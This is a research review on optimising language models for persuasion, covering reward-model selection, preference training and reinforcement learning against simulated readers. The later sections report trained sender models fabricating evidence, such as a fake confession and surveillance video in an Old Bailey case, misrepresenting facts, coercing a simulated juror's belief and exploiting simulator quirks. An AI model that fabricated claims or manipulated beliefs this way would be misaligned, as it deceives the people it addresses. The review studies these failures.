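| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
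| 20 | 1.87 | 2.2 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

With a spread of 3 points, 12 candidates give a gain of about 2.0 points, close to the 2.32 that the open models gained. Using two-thirds more candidates, 20 instead of 12, adds only about 0.3 points. Even 100 candidates would give only 1.5 times the gain of 12.

The system chooses a reply at every turn, so the 3-point spread applies to a whole conversation. If the gains from successive replies simply add up, five replies with a spread of 0.6 points each would give the same total. Individual replies therefore don't have to differ much for selection to work.

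The correlation of 0.4 has some support from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, such as steering people towards spending more. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then had four language models predict the second rating from the transcript and the first rating. The correlations between predicted and actual belief change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Individual predictions were poor, since the best model's typical error was about 20 points and actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22.

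These correlations come from comparing different conversations with different people, which is easier than comparing candidate replies to one person. A participant who writes that she had never thought of it that way has probably changed her view, and one who starts at 95 can't go up much. Such clues help to predict the outcome of a conversation, but they are the same for all 12 candidates, so they don't help to choose between them. However, Shen and colleagues used models with no training for the task, and a reward model trained on tens of thousands of outcomes should do better. These two differences have opposite effects, so 0.4 remains a guess.

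A language model's ratings of how persuasive a text is are also a poor substitute for readers' ratings. When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the persuasiveness of each conversation from 1 to 5, the correlation between its ratings and the size of the belief change was only 0.14. They tested eight other measures, mostly of deception or manipulative tactics, and found no significant correlation with belief change.

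Commercial models gained less from selection. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' extra training makes their replies more consistent, so the reward model has less variation to select from. In the formula, this means a smaller s. With a spread of 1 point instead of 3, the predicted gain at k = 20 is about 0.75, close to the 0.80 in the third study. The second study's estimate of −0.08 does not clearly contradict this, because it rests on only about 2,000 readers with the reward model and 2,000 without, and its confidence interval extends to about 0.8 in either direction.

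A lower correlation would explain the results just as well. The reward model learned mostly from conversations with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it may have been worse at judging replies from GPT-4.5, Grok-3 or the later GPT-4o, whose styles were less familiar. Researchers can estimate only the product r × s from the observed gains, which is about 1.4 points for the open models and 0.4 for the commercial models in the third study. To tell the two explanations apart, they would need to know how much the candidates' true effects differ, which would require sending readers many of the rejected replies as well.

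Selection could probably achieve more than it did in these studies. All the candidates for a given reply followed the same persuasion strategy, because the researchers wanted to measure what the reward model added beyond the choice of strategy. They therefore call their result a likely lower bound. If one candidate offered evidence, another told a story and a third asked about the reader's own experience, the candidates would vary more in how persuasive they were. The system could also change strategy during a conversation when the reader was clearly tired of statistics.

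### Training on pairs of arguments

Unlike best-of-k selection, preference optimisation uses ratings to change the model itself. It trains the model on pairs of texts to make it more likely to produce the higher-rated text in each pair. Dalmiere and colleagues tested this on people in 2026, using Anthropic's ratings.

The researchers first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model compliant, then trained it to imitate the arguments in Anthropic's collection. They didn't use the ratings at this stage, so the model learned what arguments for a claim look like, but not which of them had changed anyone's mind. The next stage used readers' reactions, in the form of pairs of winning and losing arguments.

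The method they used, *identity preference optimization*, minimises a quantity that in simplified form is

loss = (G for the winner − G for the loser − c)²

Here G is the logarithm of how many times more probable an argument has become since the start of this stage, and c is a constant that the developer chooses. The loss is smallest when the winner's G exceeds the loser's by exactly c, which keeps the model from drifting without limit. The formula doesn't include the size of the attitude change, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

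To test the results, Dalmiere and colleagues recruited 835 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of five sources of text. Participants read ten texts, spending at least 45 seconds on each, on subjects such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny. They rated their agreement with a statement before and after every text. All the texts except the neutral ones were personalised.

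| Source of the texts | Average attitude change | Change beyond neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 | – |
| Compliant base model | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| After imitating persuasive arguments | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| After preference optimisation as well | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 | −0.002 |

Imitation, which made no use of readers' reactions, raised the average change by 0.30 standard deviations (p = .006). Preference optimisation, which did use them, added 0.03, an effect indistinguishable from zero (p = .81).

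The difference between the last two trained versions has a confidence interval of about −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations, which rules out a second gain as large as the first, but preference optimisation may still have had a modest benefit. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that they would need an equivalence test to conclude that it had none. They suggest that the model may already have learned most of what it could from the collection through imitation, since both stages used the same arguments. They also point out that learning to prefer one text over another is not quite the same task as increasing the average attitude change.

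The labels may also have been too unreliable to learn from. Each winner beat its loser by at least three steps on Anthropic's seven-point scale, or 50 points out of 100. If each change comes from a single reader, the earlier assumptions (a standard deviation of 20 points and 2% of the variance due to the text) imply that the winner is on average only about 1 point better than the loser. The winner would be the better argument in about 60% of pairs, and the label would be wrong in the other 40%.

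Arguments also had a better chance of winning if their readers started low on the scale, because a reader who begins at 5 out of 7 can move up only two points. Hackenburg and colleagues corrected for this by using residuals, but Dalmiere and colleagues used the raw changes.

The gain from imitation seems to conflict with the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where imitation achieved next to nothing. Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the discrepancy. The Llama models in the earlier study could already hold a conversation and moved readers by 7.3 points, so they had less to learn from examples. The compliant base model started out barely more persuasive than neutral text. Imitation also taught it to follow an instruction to make a text more persuasive, which may account for part of its gain.

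Some of the other results are puzzling. GPT-4 had no more effect than neutral text, even though it was instructed to persuade and had information about each reader, while similar models have clearly changed attitudes in much larger studies. In a supplementary analysis, the preference-trained model was also 0.12 behind the imitation-trained one for readers with a typical starting attitude, which is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table. The researchers did not preregister the study. It is reasonable evidence that imitation can improve a weak persuader, but it does not give good grounds for ruling out preference optimisation, especially with more readers per argument.

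Developers can also collect human reactions without running an experiment. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Singh, Singla and others that searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs by the same author, close together in time and similar in meaning, but with very different numbers of likes. The search found 1.57 million pairs, far more than anyone could afford to collect by survey, and each like count reflects many people instead of one. But likes show approval, not attitude change, because a tweet can collect thousands of them from people who already agreed with it.

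### Live readers as the reward

In all of this work, the ratings came before the training. With reinforcement learning, the model would instead talk to a reader, receive her attitude change as its reward, adjust, and then talk to the next reader. No published study seems to have done this with people, though a company could do it without publishing anything.

Speed is one obstacle. Reinforcement learning alternates between producing text and adjusting the model, usually many times, and each adjustment would have to wait for new conversations. In Hackenburg and colleagues' work, which had a single round of feedback, the second study began eight weeks after the first ended. A continuous system could be much faster, but it would need a steady supply of readers.

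Noise is a bigger obstacle. If only 2% of the variance in rewards comes from the conversation, as in the earlier illustration, training needs roughly 50 times as many conversations as it would with perfectly consistent readers. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small model on about 2,700 cases, with another language model as the reader. Fifty times that number is 135,000, nearly twice the number of participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' three studies combined. At an assumed £3 per reader, that many conversations would cost about £400,000. A large AI company could easily pay that for one training run, but few university departments could.

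People also can't be returned to the attitude they had before reading a reply. One common form of reinforcement learning has the model write several replies to the same message and rewards those that do better than the group's average. This works well when only the replies differ. But each reply would have to go to a different person, so a reply could beat the average simply because its reader was easier to persuade. Subtracting a predicted rating, as Hackenburg and colleagues did to find their residuals, would remove some of that difference but not most of it.

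Collecting ratings more often could provide more information from each reader. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) presents an online platform that records people's beliefs during a conversation, instead of only before and after. If a reader's rating rises from 40 to 41 after one reply and to 50 after the next, a developer can reward the second reply more. With only a final rating, the developer couldn't tell which reply had more effect. But asking more often would probably make anchoring and demand effects worse.

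When a language model stands in for the reader, the developer can question it repeatedly without fatigue affecting its answers, and can reset it to the same starting belief as often as necessary. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* uses such a reader for reinforcement learning. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) also uses language models, to generate the 1,800 scenarios on which it trains its persuader.

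## Training against simulated readers

Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, by Liu and colleagues, describes a training run of 182 steps with 64 conversations each, or 11,648 in total. Each step covered 16 scenarios with four attempts at each, and the simulated reader began all four in the same state of mind. What the sender learns is useful with people only if the simulated reader changes its reported belief for roughly the same reasons people do.

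### The persuasion game

Researchers usually describe this training as a game between a *sender*, which writes messages, and a *receiver*, which reads them and reports a belief. The belief, written μ, is a probability between 0 and 1 that some statement is true. If μ_0 is the belief before the first message and μ_T the belief after the last one, then

reward = μ_T − μ_0

For their courtroom game, Wei and colleagues used 1,221 trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. They trained on 1,121 of them and kept 100 for testing. The sender was a Qwen model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. The juror started either neutral (0.5) or stubborn (0.1).

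The researchers trained the senders with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which rewards an attempt for beating the average of several attempts at the same case. After 100 steps, the senders invented more evidence and put more pressure on the stubborn juror. The average shift in the juror's belief had risen from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller sender and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. A juror who starts at 0.1 and moves by 0.86 ends at 0.96, which is close to certain. Economists have worked out how far an ideally rational juror would move.

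### What a rational reader would do

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) also uses a prosecutor as its example. He and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and tests to run, but he must report the result honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

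Without an investigation she acquits everyone, and with one that reveals the whole truth she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Incriminating result | Clearing result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's belief in guilt | 0.5 | 0 |

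Half of the 60 people with an incriminating result are guilty. The judge knows this, but half is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60.

Her average belief hasn't moved, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. This is true of any strategy that the reader knows about, even one that includes lies. For each possible message s, her new belief is the probability that the statement is true given s. So

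average final belief = sum over s of P(s) × P(true given s) = sum over s of P(true and s) = P(true) = μ_0

The prosecutor still gains because the judge convicts once her belief reaches 0.5. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 wins him a conviction, and lowering it to 0 loses him nothing, since she would have acquitted anyway. The reward μ_T − μ_0 has no such threshold. Rises in belief in some cases cancel falls in others, so no sender can earn more than zero on average from this kind of reader.

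If a trained sender earns a positive average, the reader must differ from the ideal. Her starting belief may have been too low. If 60% of defendants were guilty and a juror started at 0.1, a sender that proved the truth in every case would earn 0.5 on average, and the juror would be better informed. Or the reader may not allow for the sender's strategy. A judge who took every incriminating result as proof would become certain of guilt in 60 cases out of 100, so her average belief would rise from 0.3 to 0.6 even though every report was honest. The reader may also give the evidence too much weight.

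In the game by Wei and colleagues, an average final belief of 0.96 would be accurate only if 96% of the defendants were guilty. The researchers chose 0.1 as the juror's starting belief, so part of the shift may have corrected a starting belief that was too low.

Language models can be bad at accounting for a sender's strategy. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested models on truthful posts selected to suggest an unsupported conclusion. One set of eight posts concerned the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, including the release of surveillance footage and the media's interest in his character. All five model readers endorsed the conclusion that the police were leading a smear campaign, whereas an ideal reader would have considered which posts were missing. Asking models to reason through the evidence didn't prevent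 such errors.

### Training against one model

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade an 8-billion-parameter one, which stayed fixed. The larger model chose one of seven stances on a claim, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and the smaller model's reward was the number of steps by which that stance improved. Cheng and You then tested the smaller model on two models not used in training. The table gives average gains over three rounds of conversation, with a range where the two training algorithms gave different results.

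| Simulated reader | Untrained sender | Trained sender | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (used in training) | 0.21 steps | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 steps | 1.58–1.67 | 0.24–0.33 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.80 steps | 0.86–0.87 | 0.06–0.07 |

The improvement carried over to both new readers, so the sender hadn't just learned tricks that work only on the Llama model. But the choice of reader affected the score far more than training did, so a score from such a game means little unless the reader is named. Replacing Llama with Mistral raised the untrained sender's score by 1.13 steps, more than six times the gain from training against Llama. Which reader moved further also depended on the sender. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, moved Llama by 1.27 steps and Qwen by 1.06, whereas the small sender moved Qwen further than Llama.

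The reader must choose one of seven stances, so its answer changes at thresholds, and a sender could gain something even from an ideal reader. If the reader reports the stance nearest its estimate, this gain is at most one step on average. Mistral moved by more than that before any training, so either its starting stances were badly off or it was too easy to persuade.

Cheng and You also had 45 people review 149 transcripts of conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama reader. They generally found that Llama's stance changed in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. This is some evidence that Llama didn't respond at random, but it doesn't show that the same messages would have changed the reviewers' own views as much.

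### Rewarding each turn

To credit each message separately, Liu and colleagues measured the simulated reader's belief after every turn, in a method they call PROBE-RPO. Their reader was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a hidden character profile. In one scenario it played a hospital consultant whose superior wanted him to give up a treatment protocol that he had helped to pioneer. The sender was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each turn went as follows:

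1. The simulated reader writes its reply to the sender.
2. The system makes a copy of the conversation and puts three yes-or-no questions to the reader in that copy: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it is more open to the proposal than before.
3. For each question, the system takes the probability that the model's next word is "yes" and subtracts the probability that it is "no". With 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", the result is 0.8.
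4. The average of the three results is the belief B, which lies between −1 and 1. The system then deletes the copy, so the questions can't affect the rest of the conversation.

The reward for turn t is

(B_t − B_{t−1}) ÷ 2

However many turns the conversation has, their rewards add up to half the difference between the final and the initial belief, which is the same as the reward in the basic game.

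Simulated readers' replies reveal little about their beliefs, so it makes sense to measure beliefs separately. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), the measured beliefs of the models targeted for persuasion often shifted, but these models said they had reversed their position in only 0.18% of their messages and expressed a softer position in 12.4%.

In one test conversation, a lab manager had to persuade a senior scientist to preregister a study and repeat it before publishing. An opening question scored zero, and reframing the issue scored 0.01. A concrete 30-day plan with no forms or committees scored 0.72, and leaving the decision to the scientist scored another 0.24.

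Liu and colleagues combined the turn rewards with a final reward of +3 for full acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. Another model graded the sender's strategy and added or subtracted up to 2 points. They tested the results on 120 new scenarios.

| Training | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Final reward only | 35.8% | 20.8% |
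| Turn rewards only | 19.2% | 37.5% |
| Both, turn rewards weighted 0.5 | 52.5% | 20.8% |
| Both, turn rewards weighted 1 | 30.0% | 34.2% |

Turn rewards probably help because GRPO can learn only from differences in reward between attempts at the same scenario. With the final reward alone, all four attempts got the same reward 21% of the time, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. Turn rewards usually differed between those attempts.

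Doubling the weight of the turn rewards made the sender worse at getting agreement, though it moved the reader's belief just as far. Turn rewards were largest for asking about the reader's concerns, which had no clear association with acceptance, and smallest for spelling out who would do what and by when, which had the strongest. The petition experiments with people showed a similar mismatch between attitude change and signatures. The researchers trained only once at each weight, so the best weight is uncertain, but a reward for belief change alone clearly left many readers interested but uncommitted.

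A reader may also agree and then back out. Zeng et al. (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, trained a model to ask a simulated reader for donations and reduced its reward when the reader later backed out. This penalty made retractions rarer and smaller, and donations rose slightly.

### Whether simulated readers behave like people

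Many models give up correct answers easily. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, found that GPT-4o, now an older model, gave the correct answer in only 27.32% of cases after sustained misleading persuasion. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), 82.5% of the belief changes in the smallest of six models, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, happened at the first persuasive message. In some of these cases, the model may only be agreeing with the persuader. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) warns that a model may report whatever belief matches that of the person it is talking to, then give a different answer in a neutral context. This resembles a demand effect in a human experiment, but a model being trained to persuade can exploit it thousands of times.

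None of these figures comes from comparing simulated readers with people who read the same messages. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) made that comparison in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, using ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that change it. They took 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models then played the poster and judged each reply separately.

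The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time and the worst about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models and posters both favoured longer replies and ones with links. But posters were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

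Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since a poster's reaction also depends on mood and on whether they read the reply properly. Other people standing in for the poster would make mistakes too. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, models predicted people's belief change somewhat better, but they were given whole conversations, including what the person wrote. The eight models also agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, which is more worrying because they seem to share tendencies in judgement that people don't have.

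*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, by Moore and colleagues, tested simulated readers with a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. An ordinary language model playing the reader moved 0.076 further, on a scale from 0 to 1, in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 left the reader's belief at 0.03, while repetition moved it to 0.92. The researchers didn't try repetition on people, but it seems very unlikely that it would persuade them more than GPT-5 would.

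Moore and colleagues also built a simulated reader that tracks several related beliefs. For the claim that social media make people stupid, one such belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. The system splits each message into separate arguments, adjusts the relevant beliefs slightly for each one, and only then has a language model write the reply. Repetition moved this reader less than GPT-5 did. Among six persuaders, repetition ranked second with the ordinary simulated reader and last with the new one. A developer who used the ordinary reader to choose the best persuader might therefore make a very poor choice.

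It is less clear whether the new reader resembles people in other ways. A language model rated its conversations about as human-like as real ones (81 and 80 out of 100, against 65 for the ordinary reader). But its beliefs were hardly closer to those of actual people who had started from similar positions, with an average error of 0.143 against 0.145 for the ordinary reader. That comparison used 76 people and one proposition, so it is weak evidence either way.

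### Readers with known biases

Another approach is to specify how a simulated reader should update its beliefs. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, did this with formulas from psychology and economics. One of them, Grether's model, modifies Bayes' rule with two exponents:

final odds = (initial odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

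The odds are the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence. The strength of the evidence is how many times as likely it is if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. With α and β both equal to 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. An α below 1 means the reader neglects her starting belief, and a β above 1 means she overreacts to evidence. In the prosecutor's investigation described by Kamenica and Gentzkow, an incriminating result is 7/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. Under the formula, different readers who see that result end up as follows.

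| Reader | Belief after an incriminating result | Belief after a clearing result | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Overreacts to evidence (β = 2) | 0.70 | 0 | +0.12 |
| Neglects her starting belief (α = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Underreacts to evidence (β = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Moves halfway to the Bayesian answer | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 |

The last reader shows that a zero average shift doesn't prove that a reader is rational. Her belief also never reaches 0.5, so she never convicts. A prosecutor who had practised only on Bayesian judges would lose every case in front of her, which is a good reason to train a sender against more than one kind of reader.

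Large models such as GPT-5 could roughly follow these rules when Cheng and colleagues described them in the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model couldn't do so consistently, and small models' beliefs generally matched Bayes' rule less well. Cheng and You used this Llama model as their reader, partly because they held that language models approximate Bayesian reasoning. Even large models were more likely to convict when the strongest prosecution evidence came first, whereas a Bayesian juror who has heard all the evidence reaches the same belief whatever its order.

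The researchers then trained three small models to follow the formulas, rewarding each model more the closer its reported belief was to the correct one. On versions of the formulas with unfamiliar settings, the average error fell from 0.24–0.28 to 0.17–0.23. That is still large, since a persuasive conversation moves real readers by only about 0.1 on the same scale.

Senders trained against a mixture of these readers changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than senders trained only against Bayesian ones, even when the reader was GPT-5-mini. Cheng and colleagues also compared simulated readers with real decisions in 56,623 Old Bailey cases. They estimated α and β for each court session from its verdicts and gave these values to a model. Stronger models matched the real verdicts about 5% to 9% more often when given these values than when given a description of the judge's character. The formulas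 had an advantage, because α and β were estimated from the verdicts themselves. Verdicts also do not measure how far the prosecutor's speech changed anyone's mind.

### How a sender learns a simulator's quirks

Suppose a simulated reader is swayed by confident repetition. In a group of four attempts, three reasoned arguments shift its attitude by 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08, and a bare assertion shifts it by 0.60. The average is 0.19, so GRPO makes the assertion more likely and all three arguments less likely, including the best one. The sender can learn this tactic without any insight into the reader, because GRPO reinforces the assertion once the sender has produced it by chance.

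A fixed simulated reader has the same quirks in every conversation, so training keeps rewarding the sender for exploiting them. Human readers' quirks vary from person to person and mostly average out over thousands of readers.

Testing a trained sender on other models can detect part of this problem. Its gain against the reader used in training has three possible sources:

gain = a + b + c

The sender's gain from training has three parts: a comes from what would also work on people, b from what works on language models in general but not on people, and c from what works only on the model it trained against. The sender keeps a + b against a new model but only a against people. Cheng and You found that at least some of the gain transferred to a new model, which shows that c wasn't the whole gain but doesn't separate a from b. Since models agree with one another more than with people, b may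 well be large.

PROBE-RPO's sender also did well with new readers. On 60 scenarios, it won full acceptance from the Qwen reader in 51.7% of cases, from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75.0% and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45.0%. No untrained persuader in the comparison got above 38.3% with any of them. But all three readers had the same written instructions, which told them to reject vague promises and to end a conversation if the persuader kept repeating itself. A sender that has learned to satisfy those instructions should do well with any model that follows them. Liu and colleagues point out that the sender's prompt also revealed much of this procedure.

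The sender learned a plausible way to persuade someone. It asked an open question in about 80% of its first messages, then moved on to concrete plans and requests for a commitment. This might work on a real hospital consultant. But in the large British experiments, models that used deep canvassing, which also relies on asking and listening, persuaded people less than models given only a basic instruction to persuade. Those conversations were about national policy, where there is no plan for the reader to agree to, so they don't show whether the sender's approach would work on a consultant.

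An experiment could measure a directly by having some people talk to the sender from before training and others to the sender from after it. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,570 readers per version, or 3,140 conversations in total, roughly a quarter of the number in the full PROBE-RPO training run. Liu and colleagues haven't yet tested their sender on people, and Cheng and You asked people only to review transcripts.

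## What models learn when attitude change is the reward

A reward for belief change doesn't specify how to change the belief. Wei and colleagues could see how the senders in their courtroom game earned this reward, because each trial had a fixed list of real evidence and any fact not on it was invented. In open-ended persuasion, a model can make any claim about the world, so someone has to look each one up.

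The sender sees the evidence, but the juror doesn't. The sender is told to choose evidence that makes a conviction more likely and to be honest about it. After 100 training steps, both the smaller and the larger sender moved the stubborn juror's belief by 0.86 on average.

### One trial after training

In one test case, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The smaller sender opened mostly with real evidence. A constable had found the clothes under a bed in a back room and had seen Gutteridge unlock the door. The juror's belief in guilt rose from 0.1 to 0.45, and its explanation listed an eyewitness or a confession as evidence still missing.

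The sender's next message described a written confession in Gutteridge's handwriting ("I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell.") and surveillance video of the two men entering the house at 8:17 p.m. Neither was in the evidence, and the Old Bailey records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

Wei and colleagues checked the transcripts for 42 persuasion strategies, 31 of which they class as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. The note and the video are *false information*, meaning specific facts that appear nowhere in the evidence. The sender also wrote that only Gutteridge could get into the room, although the key was on the outside of the door. This is *misrepresentation*, the distortion of a real item. The sender then told the juror that the probability of guilt was now over 90%, which is *belief coercion*, or dictating what the juror should believe. It also wrote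 that a written confession is legally sufficient to convict, which Wei and colleagues call *procedural manipulation* because it misstates the rules for reaching a verdict.

Such behaviour became much more common during training. Against the stubborn juror, the senders went from making about one invented claim per trial to making more than six. By the end, nearly every trial against that juror contained at least one invented claim, compared with 73% of trials when the sender trained against the neutral juror. The number of different misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than 25%, and false information, misrepresentation and belief coercion increased most.

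The senders also invented more in two settings they had not been trained in. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house and knows facts about five of its features, such as whether it has a garage. In the other, a nutritionist advises a tired patient and knows whether each of up to five claims about diet and exercise is true. The larger sender's inventions more than doubled in both settings. A 14-billion-parameter sender showed a similar pattern in the courtroom.

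The rules for counting inventions were fairly strict. They excluded unjustified conclusions, such as "an innocent man would not flee", and exaggerated accounts of real items. The Qwen model that played the juror also did the counting. Computer science students reviewed 30 transcripts and agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts. They saw the verdicts first, which probably raised their agreement, and none of the transcripts came from senders trained on belief change alone. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the published transcripts leave little doubt that the senders invented evidence.

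### Why invented evidence paid so well

The juror had no way to catch a lie, because its instructions said that the prosecutor might hold evidence back but that any evidence he revealed was "always true". The stubborn juror was also told to give little weight to mere rhetoric and to demand decisive, corroborated proof. If the real evidence was circumstantial, the prosecutor could provide such proof only by making it up.

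A hypothetical example shows how much the juror's response to evidence should depend on her trust in the prosecutor. Suppose that 25% of guilty defendants and 0.5% of innocent ones leave a written confession. A juror who starts with a 0.10 probability of guilt and trusts the prosecutor should move to about 0.85 on hearing of a confession. Now suppose she knows that the prosecutor invents a confession in half of the cases where none exists. She will hear of one in 62.5% of cases against guilty defendants and about 50% of cases against innocent ones, so hearing of one should raise her probability only from 0.10 to 0.12.

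In Kamenica and Gentzkow's game, the prosecutor has to report honestly, so the judge is right to believe the report. Wei and colleagues kept the juror's trust but relied on an instruction to keep the sender honest, and training gave the sender no reason to follow it. The sixfold rise in inventions is therefore partly due to this design. A juror who could ask to see the note would presumably have rewarded inventions less. The design is still plausible, because people often can't check what a seller or a chatbot tells them.

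### Honest strategies also earned rewards

Wei and colleagues also examined which strategies were associated with larger shifts, using 8,800 transcripts from the stubborn juror's trials. Some trials have stronger evidence than others, and some instructions make a sender more persuasive whatever strategy it uses. To account for this, they removed the averages for each trial and for each combination of sender and instructions from both the juror's final belief and each strategy's use, then correlated the remainders.

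Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief. But logical appeals and *anchoring* (giving the juror an early piece of information as a reference point) also had a clear positive association, so an honest sender could do well too. Training strengthened whatever successful behaviour the sender produced, and inventing a confession may be easier than building a good case from circumstantial evidence.

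Causation may run the other way in some of these correlations. The sender sees the juror's belief after each message, so it may become more assertive because the juror already agrees. In a forgery trial, the larger sender put the probability of guilt at 98% or higher only in its last message, when the juror's belief had already reached 0.92. The analysis also didn't control for the number of claims a sender made, which the studies with people suggest causes much of the effect.

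### Whether the senders recognised their inventions

An invented claim may be a deliberate lie or a mistake. To find out which, Wei and colleagues took invented claims from before, halfway through and after training, and asked senders from each of these stages whether the claims were true of the case. In one version, they gave the sender only the case and its evidence. In the other, they replayed the conversation up to just before the invention, then had the judge interrupt with a question that the sender had to answer truthfully.

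Later inventions were easier to spot, which is consistent with them becoming more blatant. But the more training a sender had, the more often it accepted the same inventions as true. Senders also made more mistakes in the middle of the conversation than when they saw only the case. Wei and colleagues conclude that some inventions are errors rather than lies, and that training weakens a sender's ability to tell inventions from real evidence.

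The test can't fully establish that second conclusion, because every claim in it was false. A sender that had become more inclined to answer "true" would do worse even if it could still tell true claims from false ones as well as before. Mixing in real evidence would settle the question. Poor recognition can't be the main cause of the inventions, because senders trained to detect them almost perfectly still used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

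The senders' written reasoning is also ambiguous. In the forgery trial, the larger sender first wrote that it needed irrefutable evidence, such as a witness who had seen the defendant at work. It then listed that kind of evidence under item numbers that didn't exist, with nothing to mark the change from describing evidence it needed to presenting that evidence as real.

### Accuracy in conversations with people

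Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy as well as persuasion. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each of 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted ratings above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's ratings correlated at .84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers. According to the July 2025 preprint, these messages all came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it is less certain how well the method works on newer models.

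| Comparison | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to the open Llama models | +2.32 points | −2.22 pp |
| Llama models fine-tuned on successful conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 pp |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 points | −12.53 pp |

Only the first two rows are known to involve training on attitude change. The third is one case in which persuasion and inaccuracy rose together, which doesn't establish that a reward for persuasion caused the inaccuracy. The fine-tuned models probably became more accurate because most of the conversations they imitated came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than they were. The readers' ratings had little influence on what those models learned.

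The reward model is the closest parallel to the courtroom, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. One reason may be that it only chose among 12 drafts from a model that stayed the same. If one draft in a hundred contains an invented document, a set of 12 has about an 11% chance of including such a draft, so even a reward model that always preferred invented documents would select one only about 11% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step builds on the changes made by the last. If every step raised the odds of an invented document by 5%, the share of drafts containing one would rise from 1% to 57% in 100 steps.

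Accuracy fell much further when the researchers combined everything that made a conversation persuasive. In those conditions, 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate (29.7% in the preprint), compared with 16.0% in the average condition. The models also made four times as many claims, so a reader would have seen about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

### By-product or cause

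More persuasive conditions might be less accurate because false claims persuade people better than true ones. Alternatively, a model that makes more claims may persuade better and also get more of them wrong, in which case the falsehoods are a by-product.

Hackenburg and colleagues report evidence that inaccurate claims are a by-product of optimizing for persuasion. When they told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points compared with the ordinary information strategy. Its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .157).

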